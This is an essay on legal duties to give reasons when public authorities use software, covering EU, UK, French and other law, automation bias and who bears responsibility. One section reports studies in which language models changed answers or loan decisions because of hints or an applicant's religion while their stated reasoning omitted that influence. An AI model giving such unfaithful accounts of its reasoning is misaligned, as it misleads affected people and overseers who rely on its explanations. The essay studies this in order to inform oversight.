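In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described an experiment in which shoppers judged which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best. Shoppers chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left, but when the researchers asked why, nobody mentioned position, and nearly all denied that it could have affected them. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often explain their behaviour with a plausible theory of why anyone would act that way, much as an observer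 would.

In an experiment on "choice blindness", Petter Johansson and colleagues (2005) showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face was more attractive. In three of 15 rounds, the experimenter used sleight of hand to give participants the photograph they had rejected, then asked them to explain their choice. Participants detected no more than about a quarter of the swaps. In the other cases, they explained a choice they had not made, sometimes citing a detail, such as earrings, that appeared only in the photograph they had rejected.

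Both experiments involved quick choices about unimportant things. A caseworker who spends an afternoon on a file and takes notes should be able to give a better account of their reasons. But an official who signs a prepared draft is, like Johansson's participants, explaining a choice that someone else put in front of them. Even if the official sincerely believes that the reasons in the letter were their own, those may not be the real reasons. Judges are therefore right to distrust late explanations, even from honest officials.

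The experiments also weaken one of Sarid and Ben-Zvi's arguments. Some people object that the human mind is a black box too. Sarid and Ben-Zvi concede that officials sometimes give false reasons without knowing it, but reply that we can usually trust what people tell us about their reasons. That looks too optimistic for small choices. Their argument that the law has ways of catching false reasons is more convincing, since a court can look behind the official record when there are strong signs of bad faith.

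### How well do language models explain themselves?

Many current models write out a "chain of thought", a text in which they work through a problem before answering. Researchers often test it by adding a hint to a question. If the hint changes the answer, they check whether the chain of thought mentions it. Chen and colleagues ran this test on two models in 2025. Richard Young reports in *Lie to Me* (2026) that when a hint had influenced the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's chain of thought mentioned it only 25 per cent of the time, and DeepSeek-R1's 39 per cent.

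Young extended the test to 12 models that anyone can download. Each answered 498 multiple-choice questions, first without a hint and then with hints pointing to a wrong answer. One hint was that a Stanford professor thought the wrong answer was right. The models switched to the hinted answer in 10,276 cases, and their reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7 per cent of these. The rate ranged from 39.7 to 89.9 per cent across models. Models acknowledged the professor's opinion about half the time and a hint from a stolen answer key 79.4 per cent of the time. These figures are approximate, because a second method of classifying the same cases gave an overall rate of 82.6 per cent.

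Another of Young's results is more worrying, because Parent A would see only the finished letter. In a cruder keyword count, about 87.5 per cent of the chains of thought referred to the hint, but only 28.6 per cent of the final answers did. Young suggests that the models suppress the information. A simpler explanation is that answers to multiple-choice questions are short and nobody asked for a full account. Either way, if a municipality keeps the letter but deletes the chain of thought, it may lose the better evidence.

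*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) objects to tests of this kind, arguing that a chain of thought can be faithful without mentioning the hint. Something similar is true of officials. A colleague's remark may prompt a caseworker to reread the file, find a good ground for refusal and act on it. That ground is a real reason, even if her letter leaves out the remark. But if the remark was about Parent A's religion, Parent A would want to know about it.

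*Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on tasks closer to official decisions, giving them applications for jobs, loans and university places and changing one feature at a time. In the loan test, a sentence about the applicant's religion was added to otherwise identical applications. Across 2,500 applications, Claude Sonnet 4 approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often. In one pair with the same finances, it treated the applicant's debt as decisive when refusing one application and as outweighed by good credit when approving the other. When the added sentence changed the decision, the model cited religion as a factor only 12.4 per cent of the time.

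The effect is small, and newer models have replaced those in the study. Still, an applicant could not have discovered the effect from the reasons, which were sensible in both versions.

These explanations are incomplete, because they leave out something that influenced the decision. An explanation can also be unsound, meaning it cites something that had no influence. *Right Answer, Wrong Reason* (2026) reports many unsound explanations in medical uses of AI. Only 19.2 per cent of the symptoms that models cited had driven the answer, and even for anatomical terms the figure was 31.8 per cent. Some of the remaining symptoms may have been good grounds that made no difference because other grounds were sufficient, like the housing applicant's assets. In *Necessary or Sufficient?*, Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues (2026) allowed for this by testing both whether changing a factor changed the output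 and whether the factor alone preserved it. The three factors that models named as most influential did not reliably match the most influential ones on either test.

Training may improve this. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) describes a method that rewards a model for mentioning a factor if, and only if, the factor changes its decision. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) warns of two difficulties in testing: asking a model for an explanation may alter the decision, and the same model can give different outputs on different runs. A municipality should therefore test the exact set-up it uses, including the request for an explanation, and run each file many times.

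### Is it unfair to demand more of machines?

If both people and models often misreport why they chose something, it may seem unfair to complain only about models. Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2019) argue in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* that critics hold software to an unrealistically high standard because they overestimate how transparent people are. According to Emma Young (2022), writing for the British Psychological Society, the marketing researcher Andrea Bonezzi and colleagues similarly suspect that people wrongly believe they understand how others decide.

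People justify their decisions with what Zerilli and colleagues call practical reasons, such as what they believed and how much weight they gave each consideration. Zerilli and colleagues therefore want software to give the same kind of explanation, for example that the outcome would have been different if the applicant had driven less at night. They argue that the level of transparency we require should depend on what is at stake, not on whether a person or a machine decides. They would accept a stricter standard for machines that became much more accurate and less biased than people.

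Günther and Kasirzadeh (2021), in *Algorithmic and human decision making*, defend a double standard with two arguments. The first uses the crash of a Boeing 737 Max in 2018, in which 189 people died. An explanation in terms of practical reasons would be that the control system "believed" the nose was too high and "decided" to push it down. This leaves out the important fact that the design relied heavily on a single sensor, which was faulty. Engineers can inspect and change a design like this, but nobody can do that with a brain. They conclude that we are more responsible for what our software does than for what other people do, and should by default demand more of it.

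Their second argument is that some systems have no practical reasons we could identify. A neural network may base its output on a complicated combination of inputs that doesn't correspond to any ordinary idea. Other software can produce a readable approximation, but we cannot verify that this approximation captures what the network did.

The experiments support Zerilli and colleagues' low opinion of human self-knowledge. They don't show that people and models are equally unreliable, because choosing stockings and answering exam questions are very different tasks. They also don't make a model's practical reasons acceptable. The applicants in the loan test received exactly the kind of explanation that Zerilli and colleagues recommend, and it was misleading. We would also want to detect such reasons if officials gave them.

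Günther and Kasirzadeh's second argument is strong for scores but weaker for language models, which give readable reasons. Those reasons may be false, but this is also true of the reasons people give. Their first argument is stronger, and it doesn't depend on officials being more honest or self-aware than software. Arcuschin and colleagues could change one sentence in thousands of applications and see what happened. Williams's case for a stronger duty to look for bias in software rests on the same ability to test software, and people also have a right to some privacy, which software lacks. It is reasonable to require a check on machines that would be impossible to carry out on people.

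Zerilli and colleagues' own principle supports much the same conclusion. A flaw in a model that drafts every letter affects cases throughout the municipality, while one caseworker's bad habit affects only that caseworker's files. More is at stake with the model, so the municipality should check its drafts more. Zerilli and colleagues reject a similar argument because some human decisions also affect millions of people, but few caseworkers make such decisions.

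The stricter standard applies to what the municipality does before it relies on such letters, so Parent A's letter need not be any longer. Suppose the reason stated in the software's draft refusal is that the attacks do not happen every week. The municipality should take a sample of similar files, change the attacks to weekly ones, make sure that no other ground for refusal remains, and run the files again. If the software still recommends refusal, the frequency of the attacks was not the real reason.

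## What extra duties does the law impose when a machine takes part?

The municipality owes Parent A the ordinary reasons whether or not it used software. In much of Europe, it now has further duties if it did. It may have to tell Parent A that it used software, explain what the software did with the family's data, or have a person look at the case again.

Some of these rules apply based on whether a person took a real part in the decision, and others based on the kind of software or the subject of the decision, so they don't all cover the same versions of Parent A's case.

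### When a score is itself the decision

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is the EU's main law on personal data. Article 22 gives people the right "not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal effects for them, as a refused benefit does, or affects them in a similarly significant way. The right does not apply if the person explicitly consents, if the decision is necessary for a contract, or if a law authorises it and lays down suitable safeguards. Public authorities mostly rely on the last exception. Parent A's file also contains medical records, and the GDPR allows a solely automated decision based on health data only with explicit consent or for reasons of substantial public interest laid down in law.

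The word "solely" seems to let authorities avoid the rule easily by having a caseworker glance at a score before refusing an application. The EU Court of Justice made this harder in a case about SCHUFA, a German company that calculates how likely people are to repay a loan. A lender had refused someone credit after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA. SCHUFA argued that it had only calculated the score and that the lender had made the decision.

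In December 2023 the Court held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if lenders "draw strongly" on it, according to Matheson's *CJEU Delivers Important Decision on Automated Decision-making Under the GDPR*. The law firm Pinsent Masons explains that the score had a "determining role" because a bad one would inevitably lead to a refusal. The Court also took into account that SCHUFA was best placed to explain the score. If only the lender's final step had counted as the decision, the applicant could have demanded an explanation only from the lender, which probably didn't have one.

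The case was about private lending, but the reasoning also fits a benefits office. If the municipality's caseworkers refuse nearly everyone with a high risk score, the score is probably an automated decision under Article 22, even though a caseworker drafts the letter and the head of office signs it. If a national agency calculated the score, the agency has duties to Parent A too. The refusal remains the municipality's act, but the agency must also explain its part, so using a machine can increase the number of bodies that must answer for a decision.

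### What must the explanation contain?

Under Article 15, people subject to such a decision can ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved". The Court of Justice considered what this means in a dispute over a €10-a-month phone contract. *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025) describes how an Austrian phone company refused the contract to a customer known as CK after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet. CK had a good credit score and wanted to know what had happened.

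NYU's *Explaining Credit Scores* describes a long list of disclosures that an expert proposed in the Austrian proceedings. Under the proposal, Dun & Bradstreet would have had to show how it turned information into a score, which value it gave CK for each feature, and what range of raw information would have produced the same value. It would also have had to list other consumers it had scored under the same rules.

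In February 2025 the Court ruled that a company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, clearly enough for the person to understand which of their data it used and how (Mondaq's *Signposts from Luxembourg* summarises the ruling). Neither a complicated formula nor a description of every step is enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell people how far different data would have changed the result. A company that wants to protect a trade secret must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or the court, which then weighs the two interests.

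The ruling partly supports the argument for one standard of reasons, because the Court, like Olsen and his co-authors, saw little use in giving people formulas. But the ruling requires a causal explanation, which their standard does not. The municipality would have to say, for example, "if the hospital had recorded weekly attacks, the software would have recommended approval". A caseworker who refused the claim without software would not have to say how she would have decided on other facts.

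Such an explanation could help the father whose sex lowered his score, because an honest account of which data the software used, and how, would have to include his sex.

### Why the British safeguards miss most hybrid decisions

The UK kept the GDPR when it left the EU and has since amended it. Under the new Article 22C, in force since 5 February 2026, people subject to a significant and solely automated decision must receive information about it, and they can make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Huq (2026), in *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs*, points out that these safeguards do not cover decisions with meaningful human involvement, even if AI materially influenced the outcome.

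The exclusion follows from the definition, since British law treats a decision as solely automated only if no person was meaningfully involved in it. This makes some sense for human intervention, which is unnecessary if a caseworker has already considered the file properly. The other safeguards are harder to explain, because an applicant may need information about a misleading score just as much when a conscientious caseworker believed it. British courts also do not have to follow *SCHUFA*, which the EU Court decided after the UK had left the EU.

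Huq would apply an older rule to software. In the *Tameside* case of 1976, the House of Lords held that an official must take reasonable steps to get the information a decision requires. An education minister had ordered a newly elected council to go ahead with its predecessor's plan to abolish grammar schools. He thought the council could not select pupils for those schools in time because teachers were threatening not to cooperate, but he had not found out whether the selection could work without them. Huq argues that an authority that relies heavily on an AI recommendation should likewise inquire into whether the system is suitable and reliable, as well as into the facts of the case.

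In Britain, this would give Parent A a ground for challenging the refusal, but not a very strong one, because courts step in only if no reasonable authority could have thought its inquiries sufficient. The legal scholar Paul Craig wonders whether that test is strict enough for AI, and suggests closer review where fundamental rights are at risk. Huq thinks the existing test is enough, because the information an official needs already depends on how much the official relies on the system. The *Tameside* duty also applies to manual decisions, so Parent A could use it against a medical adviser's unchecked list.

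### The right to an explanation in the AI Act

*Reasoned A(I)dministration* found gaps in the duty to give reasons that the draft of the EU's AI Act did not fill. Article 86 of the final version includes a right to an explanation. If an authority bases a decision on the output of a "high-risk" AI system, the person affected can ask the authority for a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and of the main elements of the decision. This right applies only if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects and the person considers that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights.

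Article 86 doesn't contain the word "solely", so it also covers hybrid decisions. Its main limit is that it applies only to uses the Act lists as high-risk, such as evaluating whether people are eligible for "essential public assistance benefits and services". Compensation for a parent who cannot work because a child is ill probably qualifies. Many grants and licences are not on the list, however much they matter to the applicant.

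Authorities that use a high-risk system must also keep its logs and assign competent people to oversee it. Public bodies must generally assess its effect on fundamental rights before they start using it. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed simplifying parts of the Act in a package known as the Digital Omnibus, which also affected the Act's timetable. Anyone who wants to rely on Article 86 will therefore need to check the amended text to see which duties already apply to the system.

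### France requires a notice

France has had a broader rule since its Law for a Digital Republic of 2016. If an authority bases an individual decision on an algorithm, it must say so in the decision, along with the algorithm's purpose and the person's right to know more. On request, the authority must explain how far and in what way the algorithm contributed, which data it used and where they came from, which parameters and weights it applied to the person's situation, and what operations it carried out. The explanation must be intelligible and must not reveal legally protected secrets. Authorities with more than 50 staff must also publish the rules of their main algorithms online.

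The rule evidently covers algorithms that made only part of the decision, because the authority has to explain how far the algorithm contributed. Since July 2020, people have been able to have a decision annulled if the notice was missing, at least if the decision was fully automated.

In 2018 the Constitutional Council, which reviews French statutes, allowed authorities to base individual decisions on an algorithm alone, under several conditions. The algorithm may not process sensitive data such as health records, and a person must decide any administrative appeal. The authority must also control the processing and any changes to it, so that it can explain to people "in detail and in an intelligible form" how it handled their case. An authority therefore cannot let a system decide alone if the system rewrites its own rules without the authority checking and approving them. According to Maximilien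 Lanna, who wrote the French part of a recent comparative study, an unexplainable machine-learning system can only support a human decision-maker.

The table shows how each of these rules would apply to the four versions of Parent A's refusal if the municipality were subject to it. The table assumes that the relevant parts of the AI Act are in force.

| Version | GDPR Articles 15 and 22 | UK Article 22C | AI Act Article 86 | French rules |
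|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manual | Do not apply | Does not apply | Does not apply | Do not apply |
| Hybrid, with a risk score | Apply if the caseworker draws strongly on the score | Applies only if no official was meaningfully involved | Probably applies, since the score helps to decide eligibility | Notice and, on request, an explanation if the refusal is based on the score |
| Hybrid, with a machine-written draft | Probably apply if the head of office simply follows the draft | Applies only if no official was meaningfully involved | Probably applies if the software assessed the claim, but not if it only improved the wording | Notice and, on request, an explanation if the refusal is based on the draft |
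| Fully automated | Apply, and a law must permit the decision and protect the applicant | Applies | Probably applies | Not allowed, because the file contains health data |

None of these provisions applies to the manual version, although it contains the same mistake.

### Three applicants in eleven legal systems

In the comparative study, published in the *Italian Journal of Public Law* in 2026, lawyers reporting on ten countries and the EU answered questions about the same invented cases. Their answers are predictions, often by a single author, but they show where the legal systems differ on the same facts.

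Zußner and Wang (2026), in *Case 1*, and the reporters on nine other systems discuss a restaurant owner who applies online for a €5,000 Covid bonus. The website blocks her application and displays a message that she is not eligible, without giving a reason. The office then tells her that this was a formal refusal. In a similar real dispute in the Netherlands, an applicant for Covid support had received only a screen message that his housing costs were too low. The authority argued that this was not a decision he could challenge, but an Amsterdam court held in 2022 that it was. The Australian tax office, by contrast, successfully argued in *Pintarich* that a letter was not a decision.

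None of the reporters thinks that automation would prevent a court from reviewing the refusal. Gordon Anthony, the UK reporter, reasons that a decision is either lawful or not, whatever form of automation produced it. But the restaurant owner's best argument varies by country. In France she could have the refusal annulled because it lacked the notice about the algorithm, an argument she could not use if a clerk had made the decision. In Germany the lack of reasons makes the refusal defective, but the authority can still supply them in court, and she gets the bonus only if she meets the conditions.

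In *Case 2*, Zußner, Wang and their colleagues (2026) consider a hybrid decision. An applicant wants a licence to sell newspapers and maps from a kiosk. An AI program assesses factors such as traffic and population density and produces a negative opinion. The local authority refuses the licence, giving as its only reason that it would be "contrary to the public interest".

The reporters on Germany, Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer, treat the kiosk licence decision as fully automated and therefore unlawful, because German law does not allow software alone to decide a matter that requires discretion. Leonardo Parona, reporting on EU law, treats it as a human decision that relies heavily on AI. He also considers it unlawful, but because the reasons given are inadequate, and he doubts that Article 86 applies to a kiosk licence. The German classification is understandable, since the authority only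 repeated the program's opinion. But if experts classify the same short set of facts differently, officials and applicants will find it hard to know which rules apply.

The legal systems differ most on whether a person must check the result. In *Case 3* of Zußner (2026), a school system uses an algorithm to assign teachers. It places a highly ranked teacher far from home, while lower-ranked colleagues get their first choice. No official checks the placement.

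| Legal system | Is the lack of a human check a problem? |
|---|---|
| Germany | Yes. The placement is unlawful because it requires evaluation |
| Italy | Yes, unless a law provides for automation or the teacher consented |
| France | Not in itself, if the authority meets the conditions on disclosure and control |
| Netherlands | Not at first, but people must fully reconsider the placement if the teacher objects |
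| United States | Probably not. The federal government has dropped its requirement that agencies offer human review |

The Dutch solution is attractive for an authority with thousands of routine cases, because officials spend their time on the people who object. It does less for people who don't know they can object or don't suspect a mistake. In Parent A's case, the official who reconsidered the refusal would also need a newer list of diagnoses.

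Despite these differences, Conticelli, in *Administrative Decisions Affecting Individuals*, concludes from the first two cases that in many countries the basic requirement of legal accountability is the same whatever form a decision takes. De Bellis (2026), in *Automated Administrative Restrictive Decisions*, finds a general trend towards more human oversight and a wider duty to give reasons as automation increases, though legal systems still differ on access to source code and training data.

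### Should the rules follow the decision or the machine?

Olsen and colleagues want one standard for people and machines, so they object to adding requirements for automated decisions alone. In their view, any further requirement worth having should apply to every decision-maker, and the rules should depend on how serious a decision is, regardless of how it was made. Parent A's loss is equally serious in all four versions, so on this view Parent A should have the same protection in each.

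In the study's closing chapter, *Automated Administrative Decisions and Due Process*, Ferrari Zumbini argues that automation leaves the guarantees of fair procedure "neither neutralised nor preserved unchanged". The authority still answers for its decision, and also for choosing, setting up and supervising the software, much as a manufacturer answers for a product. Ferrari Zumbini adds two newer principles, human supervision and traceability. Traceability means keeping records from which someone can reconstruct what the software did.

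Her best argument is that software can change when officials use their judgement. In a manual decision, a caseworker decides what "serious" means while considering Parent A's file. With software, someone may decide this for all future applicants by choosing a threshold or training data. A duty that concerns only the letter to Parent A comes too late to affect that choice.

An Estonian case supports her. In 2023 a court in Tallinn considered an algorithm that assigned children to schools. The algorithm apparently gave more weight to spreading pupils evenly than to what suited each child. The court held that an authority that orders such a system is responsible for the parameters the authority provides. If the authority sets the wrong task, the result is also wrong, and the authority must correct it.

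The two sides are closer than they first appear. Ferrari Zumbini also writes that the classic principles remain "intact in essence", and Olsen and his co-authors consider transparency desirable for building trust in AI. They disagree about whether the law needs separate duties for choosing and maintaining a decision-making tool. Olsen and his co-authors observe that no authority has to describe a caseworker's education, vetting and training when it explains a refusal. The AI Act requires similar information about high-risk software, although most of it goes into assessments and technical records rather than the refusal letter.

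The difference is justified because software affects more cases than one caseworker does and is easier to test, the same reasons that justify stricter checks on machine-written drafts. But a template or a list of diagnoses can also affect many cases, which is a reason to check it too. European law already takes some account of how serious a decision is, since Article 22 covers only significant decisions and the AI Act singles out particular uses, but it still makes the extra duties depend on a machine being involved. If the law had required the yearly check of diagnoses that Thompson's proposal suggests, with or without software, the municipality would have had a chance to catch the mistake in all four versions of Parent A's case.

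## Is the official who signs a machine's recommendation really responsible for it?

Many of the extra duties in European law weaken or disappear once a person takes a real part in the decision. Legislators evidently trust that person to catch the machine's mistakes, and Italy has based a rule about responsibility on this trust. Article 14 of Law 132 of 2025 (Gazzetta Ufficiale, *Disposizioni e deleghe al Governo in materia di intelligenza artificiale*, 2025) lets public bodies use AI only to support their decisions. The person who decides remains "l'unica responsabile" (the only one responsible) for any decision or procedure in which the body used AI.

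### What Article 14 asks of the official

In *Intelligenza artificiale ed attività amministrativa, alla luce della legge n. 132/2025*, Manganaro (2025) takes the article to mean that whoever draws up a decision is responsible for it even if AI helped. If Parent A's municipality were Italian, the head of office could not excuse the refusal by saying that the software had recommended it.

"The only one" probably means that the machine bears no share of the responsibility. It could also mean that no other person does, in which case the official would answer alone for a tool that a director bought and a company trained. That would be harsh, and it fits badly with both the rest of the article and the Council of State's December 2019 ruling on algorithms in public decisions. The article requires public bodies to take technical, organisational and training measures so that staff use AI responsibly.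 In the ruling, as Manganaro recounts, the court reasoned that choosing and entering data is never neutral, so the results follow from choices that people made. The people who make those choices are often not the officials who sign the decisions.

Article 14 adds little on attribution, because the refusal is the municipality's act with or without it. It matters more for answerability, because it identifies a person who has to defend the decision. But a statute cannot make anyone blameworthy, and an official who signs a machine's drafts all day may have little of the knowledge and control that blame requires.

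Adensamer, Gsenger and Klausner (2021), in *Computer Says No*, argue that people can bear responsibility for an algorithm's advice only if they have the skills and knowledge to understand and question it. They observe that when an employer introduces such a system, staff usually stay responsible for their decisions, although they had no say in the change and must now decide faster. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes two further conditions, that the system must respond to the person's reasons and that someone must be able to trace its behaviour to a person who understood it and could influence it.

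The head of office therefore needs to know that the software learned from old decisions, and roughly where it tends to go wrong. They also need the hospital's letter, enough time to read it, and the freedom to reject the draft without getting into trouble. In June 2025, the Council of State similarly required a human contribution capable of checking, validating or refuting the automated decision. Italian public bodies must arrange this with the staff, equipment and money they already have, because Article 14 provides nothing extra.

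### A duty to ask about the software

English law approaches the matter through the *Tameside* duty to make reasonable inquiries before deciding, which Huq would extend to the AI system itself.

In the case itself, Lord Diplock asked whether the minister who had ordered the council to abolish its grammar schools had put the right question to himself and taken reasonable steps to get the information needed to answer it. The right question was whether the difficulties of selecting pupils made it unreasonable for the council to go ahead, not whether its selection procedure was satisfactory.

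A caseworker with a risk score can fail on both points. The Danish statute makes the claim depend on whether the child's illness is serious, but the score measures how closely the application resembles earlier refusals. A caseworker who treats the score as the answer has therefore asked the wrong question, even if the score is accurate. The caseworker may also lack information about the system's reliability, which Huq notes depends on its training data, its design and how well it has been tested. Someone at the municipality should have asked how old the training decisions were and how often the software was wrong about rare illnesses. In *AI in local decision making old duties new risks*, the law firm Browne Jacobson similarly warns English councils about relying on inputs whose origin or quality they cannot explain.

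The duty to make inquiries is fairly weak in court. In the *Plantagenet Alliance* case of 2014, about where to rebury King Richard III, the High Court held that it is mainly up to the authority to decide which inquiries to make. To win, a claimant must show that the missing information was so central that the decision was irrational without it, not just that more inquiries would have been sensible.

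This weakness explains why Paul Craig suggests stricter review for AI. Huq replies that the existing test can adapt. That reply is consistent with *Balajigari* (2019), in which the Court of Appeal said that the wider an authority's discretion, the more important it is that the authority has the relevant information. Likewise, if an authority relies heavily on an AI recommendation, facts about the system could become central to a rational decision.

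Judges could use the test this way, as Huq says, but they may hesitate to call an authority irrational for doing what all its neighbours do. If fifty councils buy the same software based on the same sales presentation, asking no further questions may come to look normal. Craig's stricter review would be less vulnerable to this problem.

In either version, the duty makes more sense for an authority than for an individual official. A caseworker cannot examine 9,400 training decisions between appointments, but the municipality can have someone examine them once and report the findings to staff. If nobody did, the refusal may be unlawful even though the official who signed it was as careful as the job allowed.

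### How often do people correct the machine?

Article 14 assumes that officials will notice when a recommendation is wrong. The main reason to doubt this is automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output even when other evidence contradicts it. According to *Automation Bias and the Principles of Judicial Review* (2023), researchers first identified it in cockpit crews, who used automated cues as a shortcut instead of searching carefully for information. Officials can likewise follow bad advice, or miss a problem because the software didn't flag it.

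The best-known figure on how often officials overrule a machine comes from Polish job centres. From 2014 a computer sorted unemployed people into three profiles, which determined the help they could get. Staff could change the profile but did so in only 0.58 per cent of cases, according to figures publicised by the Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital rights group. Observers attributed this to lack of time, fear of supervisors and a belief that the computer was objective.

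The figure alone doesn't prove rubber-stamping, because staff had little to change if the computer was almost always right. But if it was wrong in 5 per cent of cases, 50 out of 1,000 people would have had the wrong profile, and staff would have changed about six, leaving at least 44 mistakes in place. Frequent changes aren't necessarily better. If staff had changed 300 of the 1,000 profiles, at least 250 of those would already have been correct. Whether officials overrule the machine in the right cases matters more than how often they do it.

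Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, reviewed 41 laws, bills, guidelines and other policy documents from around the world. Twenty restricted decisions made "solely" by automated means, 14 emphasised that people keep their discretion, and seven required human involvement to be "meaningful", though none of the seven defined that word precisely. Green then compared what these policies expected of people with research on how people behave, and concluded that people mostly don't meet those expectations.

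Some of that research shows people trusting algorithms too much. Police officers in London judged a facial recognition system's matches to be correct about three times as often as they were. Other research shows people overruling algorithms often and badly. American judges frequently rejected recommendations to release defendants before trial, which increased detention, and they often treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score.

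More recent work only partly changes this picture. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI in courts, describes a study of the Public Safety Assessment, a tool that advises American judges on releasing defendants before trial. Judges who received its recommendations followed them 70 per cent of the time. Their error rates in predicting who would reoffend did not differ significantly from those of a control group. The 70 per cent may exaggerate the tool's influence, because it includes cases in which the judge would have made the same decision without it.

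The review also covers recent studies in which people often overrode AI recommendations, so Poland's very low override rate is not typical of every setting. In research from 2025, some judges did better than the algorithm. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* mentions that judges in Kentucky adjusted to a risk tool's recommendations at first, then drifted back to their old habits. An authority that measures overrides only in the first month could therefore be misled.

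Results from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, are more encouraging. When someone reports possible child neglect or abuse there, a program estimates how likely it is that the child will be removed from home within two years. A call screener sees the score and recommends whether the county should investigate. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) made use of a technical fault that had caused the program to display some wrong scores. Staff were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even when they needed a supervisor's approval to override it. According to *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026), a later analysis found that the algorithm alone would have produced a gap of 20 per cent between the rates at which Black and white children were selected for investigation, whereas the gap with the staff's decisions was 9 per cent.

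One possible explanation for the conflicting results is that people correct a machine well when they have information it lacks. A call screener hears what the caller says, while the Allegheny score comes from administrative records. Someone who sees only a prediction has no basis for correcting it. *Discretion in the Loop* (2025), a study of college advisers who used an algorithm, therefore asks whether the advisers contribute information that the algorithm lacks. It also cites evidence that people misjudge when to use what they know, relying too much on algorithms in the cases where their own insight is more valuable and too little in the others.

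If this explanation is right, the caseworker who has read the hospital's letter is a better check on Parent A's score than the head of office, who has the final word but may see only the draft. This is still a guess about benefits offices. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) points out that much of the research on human oversight uses artificial tasks, and much of the rest is purely conceptual. Call screening and bail are real settings, but neither involves a fluent letter that already contains plausible reasons.

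### Do people trust a human adviser any less?

In the manual version of Parent A's case, the caseworker relied on half a page from a medical adviser. If people follow human advice as readily as a machine's, automation has not made this part of the problem worse.

Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc tested this in three experiments in the Netherlands. Participants received a prediction about a teacher's performance that conflicted with other evidence. Some learned that the prediction came from an algorithm, others that it came from a human expert. In the first two experiments, with 605 and 904 people, participants were no more inclined to follow the algorithm than the expert. In the second, they were more inclined to follow a prediction of poor performance if the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority. Whether the prediction came from the algorithm or the expert again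 made no significant difference.

The third experiment involved 1,345 civil servants, who didn't favour the algorithm either. This time the teacher's ethnicity made no difference. The experiment took place shortly after the childcare benefits scandal, in which the Dutch tax authority had wrongly accused thousands of parents of fraud, partly through a discriminatory algorithm. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the scandal had made officials more alert to discrimination. If so, training might create some of that alertness, though it could also fade as press coverage declines.

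Other experiments found more deference to machines. Sele and Chugunova had 292 people make predictions with advice from either an algorithm or another participant, and people followed the algorithm more closely. They were also less likely to correct the least accurate recommendations, which are the ones a reviewer most needs to catch. *Measurement in AI Policy* (2020) describes experiments in which laypeople gave advice more weight when it came from an algorithm than when the same advice came from a person, a tendency called "algorithm appreciation". This preference weakened when they had to choose between the algorithm's estimate and their own. In one of the experiments, 70 national security professionals relied on algorithmic advice less than 301 laypeople did, because they heavily discounted advice of any kind.

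These results conflict less than they seem to, because the human adviser in the Dutch experiments was an expert, whereas Sele and Chugunova compared the algorithm with an ordinary participant. A municipality's medical adviser is an expert, so the Dutch result fits Parent A's case more closely. It gives some support to the claim that responsibility is unchanged, since a caseworker who copies a score without thinking seems to make much the same mistake as one who copies the adviser's half page.

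A caseworker who has doubts is still better off with the adviser. She can call and ask which list of diagnoses the adviser used, and the adviser may check and find that it is out of date. She can't question a bare score this way. A language model would answer her, but its answer may not be the real reason for the recommendation.

### The moral crumple zone

Suppose the newspapers find out that the municipality has refused dozens of families because of an outdated diagnosis. The head of office signed every letter. The director explains that the software only makes recommendations and that a person checks each one, so that person must have been careless.

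The anthropologist Madeleine Elish calls this position a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone collapses in a crash to protect the people inside. In a moral crumple zone, the nearest person takes the blame for a system they had little control over, which protects the system's reputation and its designers. One of Elish's examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. The autopilot switched off after ice blocked the speed sensors, and the pilots suddenly had to fly by hand in conditions for which automation had left them little practice. The pilots received much of the public blame.

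Green describes how police in Detroit arrested a Black man because of a facial recognition match that was clearly wrong. The three companies behind the system blamed the officers who had used it. The police chief also blamed "sloppy" investigative work, denied that facial recognition had failed, and said that a detective and a commanding officer had been disciplined. But he had admitted that the system was wrong 96 per cent of the time. The department's leaders had chosen to use it in the American city with the largest share of Black residents, even though such systems were known to be less accurate for Black faces.

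Green concludes persuasively that the chief and the companies were more responsible than the officers, but the officers were not blameless. The software did not prevent them from looking for other evidence before making an arrest, and Green himself accepts that they could have investigated more thoroughly. They had more control than the pilots flying over the Atlantic had. The officers in Detroit deserved some of the blame, but it was unfair that they took all of it.

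Green also criticises a way of talking about algorithms that lets an authority take credit when a system works and blame the human reviewer when it fails. Austria's employment service, for example, praised the algorithm it used to sort job seekers as objective and precise. When critics objected, the service described it as only a "second opinion" for staff to review.

Authorities can end up in a similar position to the official who signs. In *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), the UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights criticises the freedom of powerful technology companies to pass liability on to the organisations that use their systems, even though those organisations are often less able to spot the risks. The committee wants responsibility to lie with whoever can best prevent the harm. On that principle, the head of office should be held responsible for failing to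 read the hospital's letter, and the people who chose the training data for the old diagnosis.

According to *Humans in the Loop*, from London's local government technology and innovation office (LOTI), some London councils now name one officer as the "human-in-the-loop" for an AI system. This helps with answerability, because everyone knows whom to ask. But if the officer can only approve the system's letters, and can't suspend it when it goes wrong, the arrangement also creates a crumple zone, because the council has mainly decided in advance whom to blame.

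### What would make the review real?

The usual reply to Elish and Green is that authorities have simply organised human review badly. On this view, if officials had time, training, the authority to refuse and figures on how the system performs, they would no longer be blamed for something they can't control.

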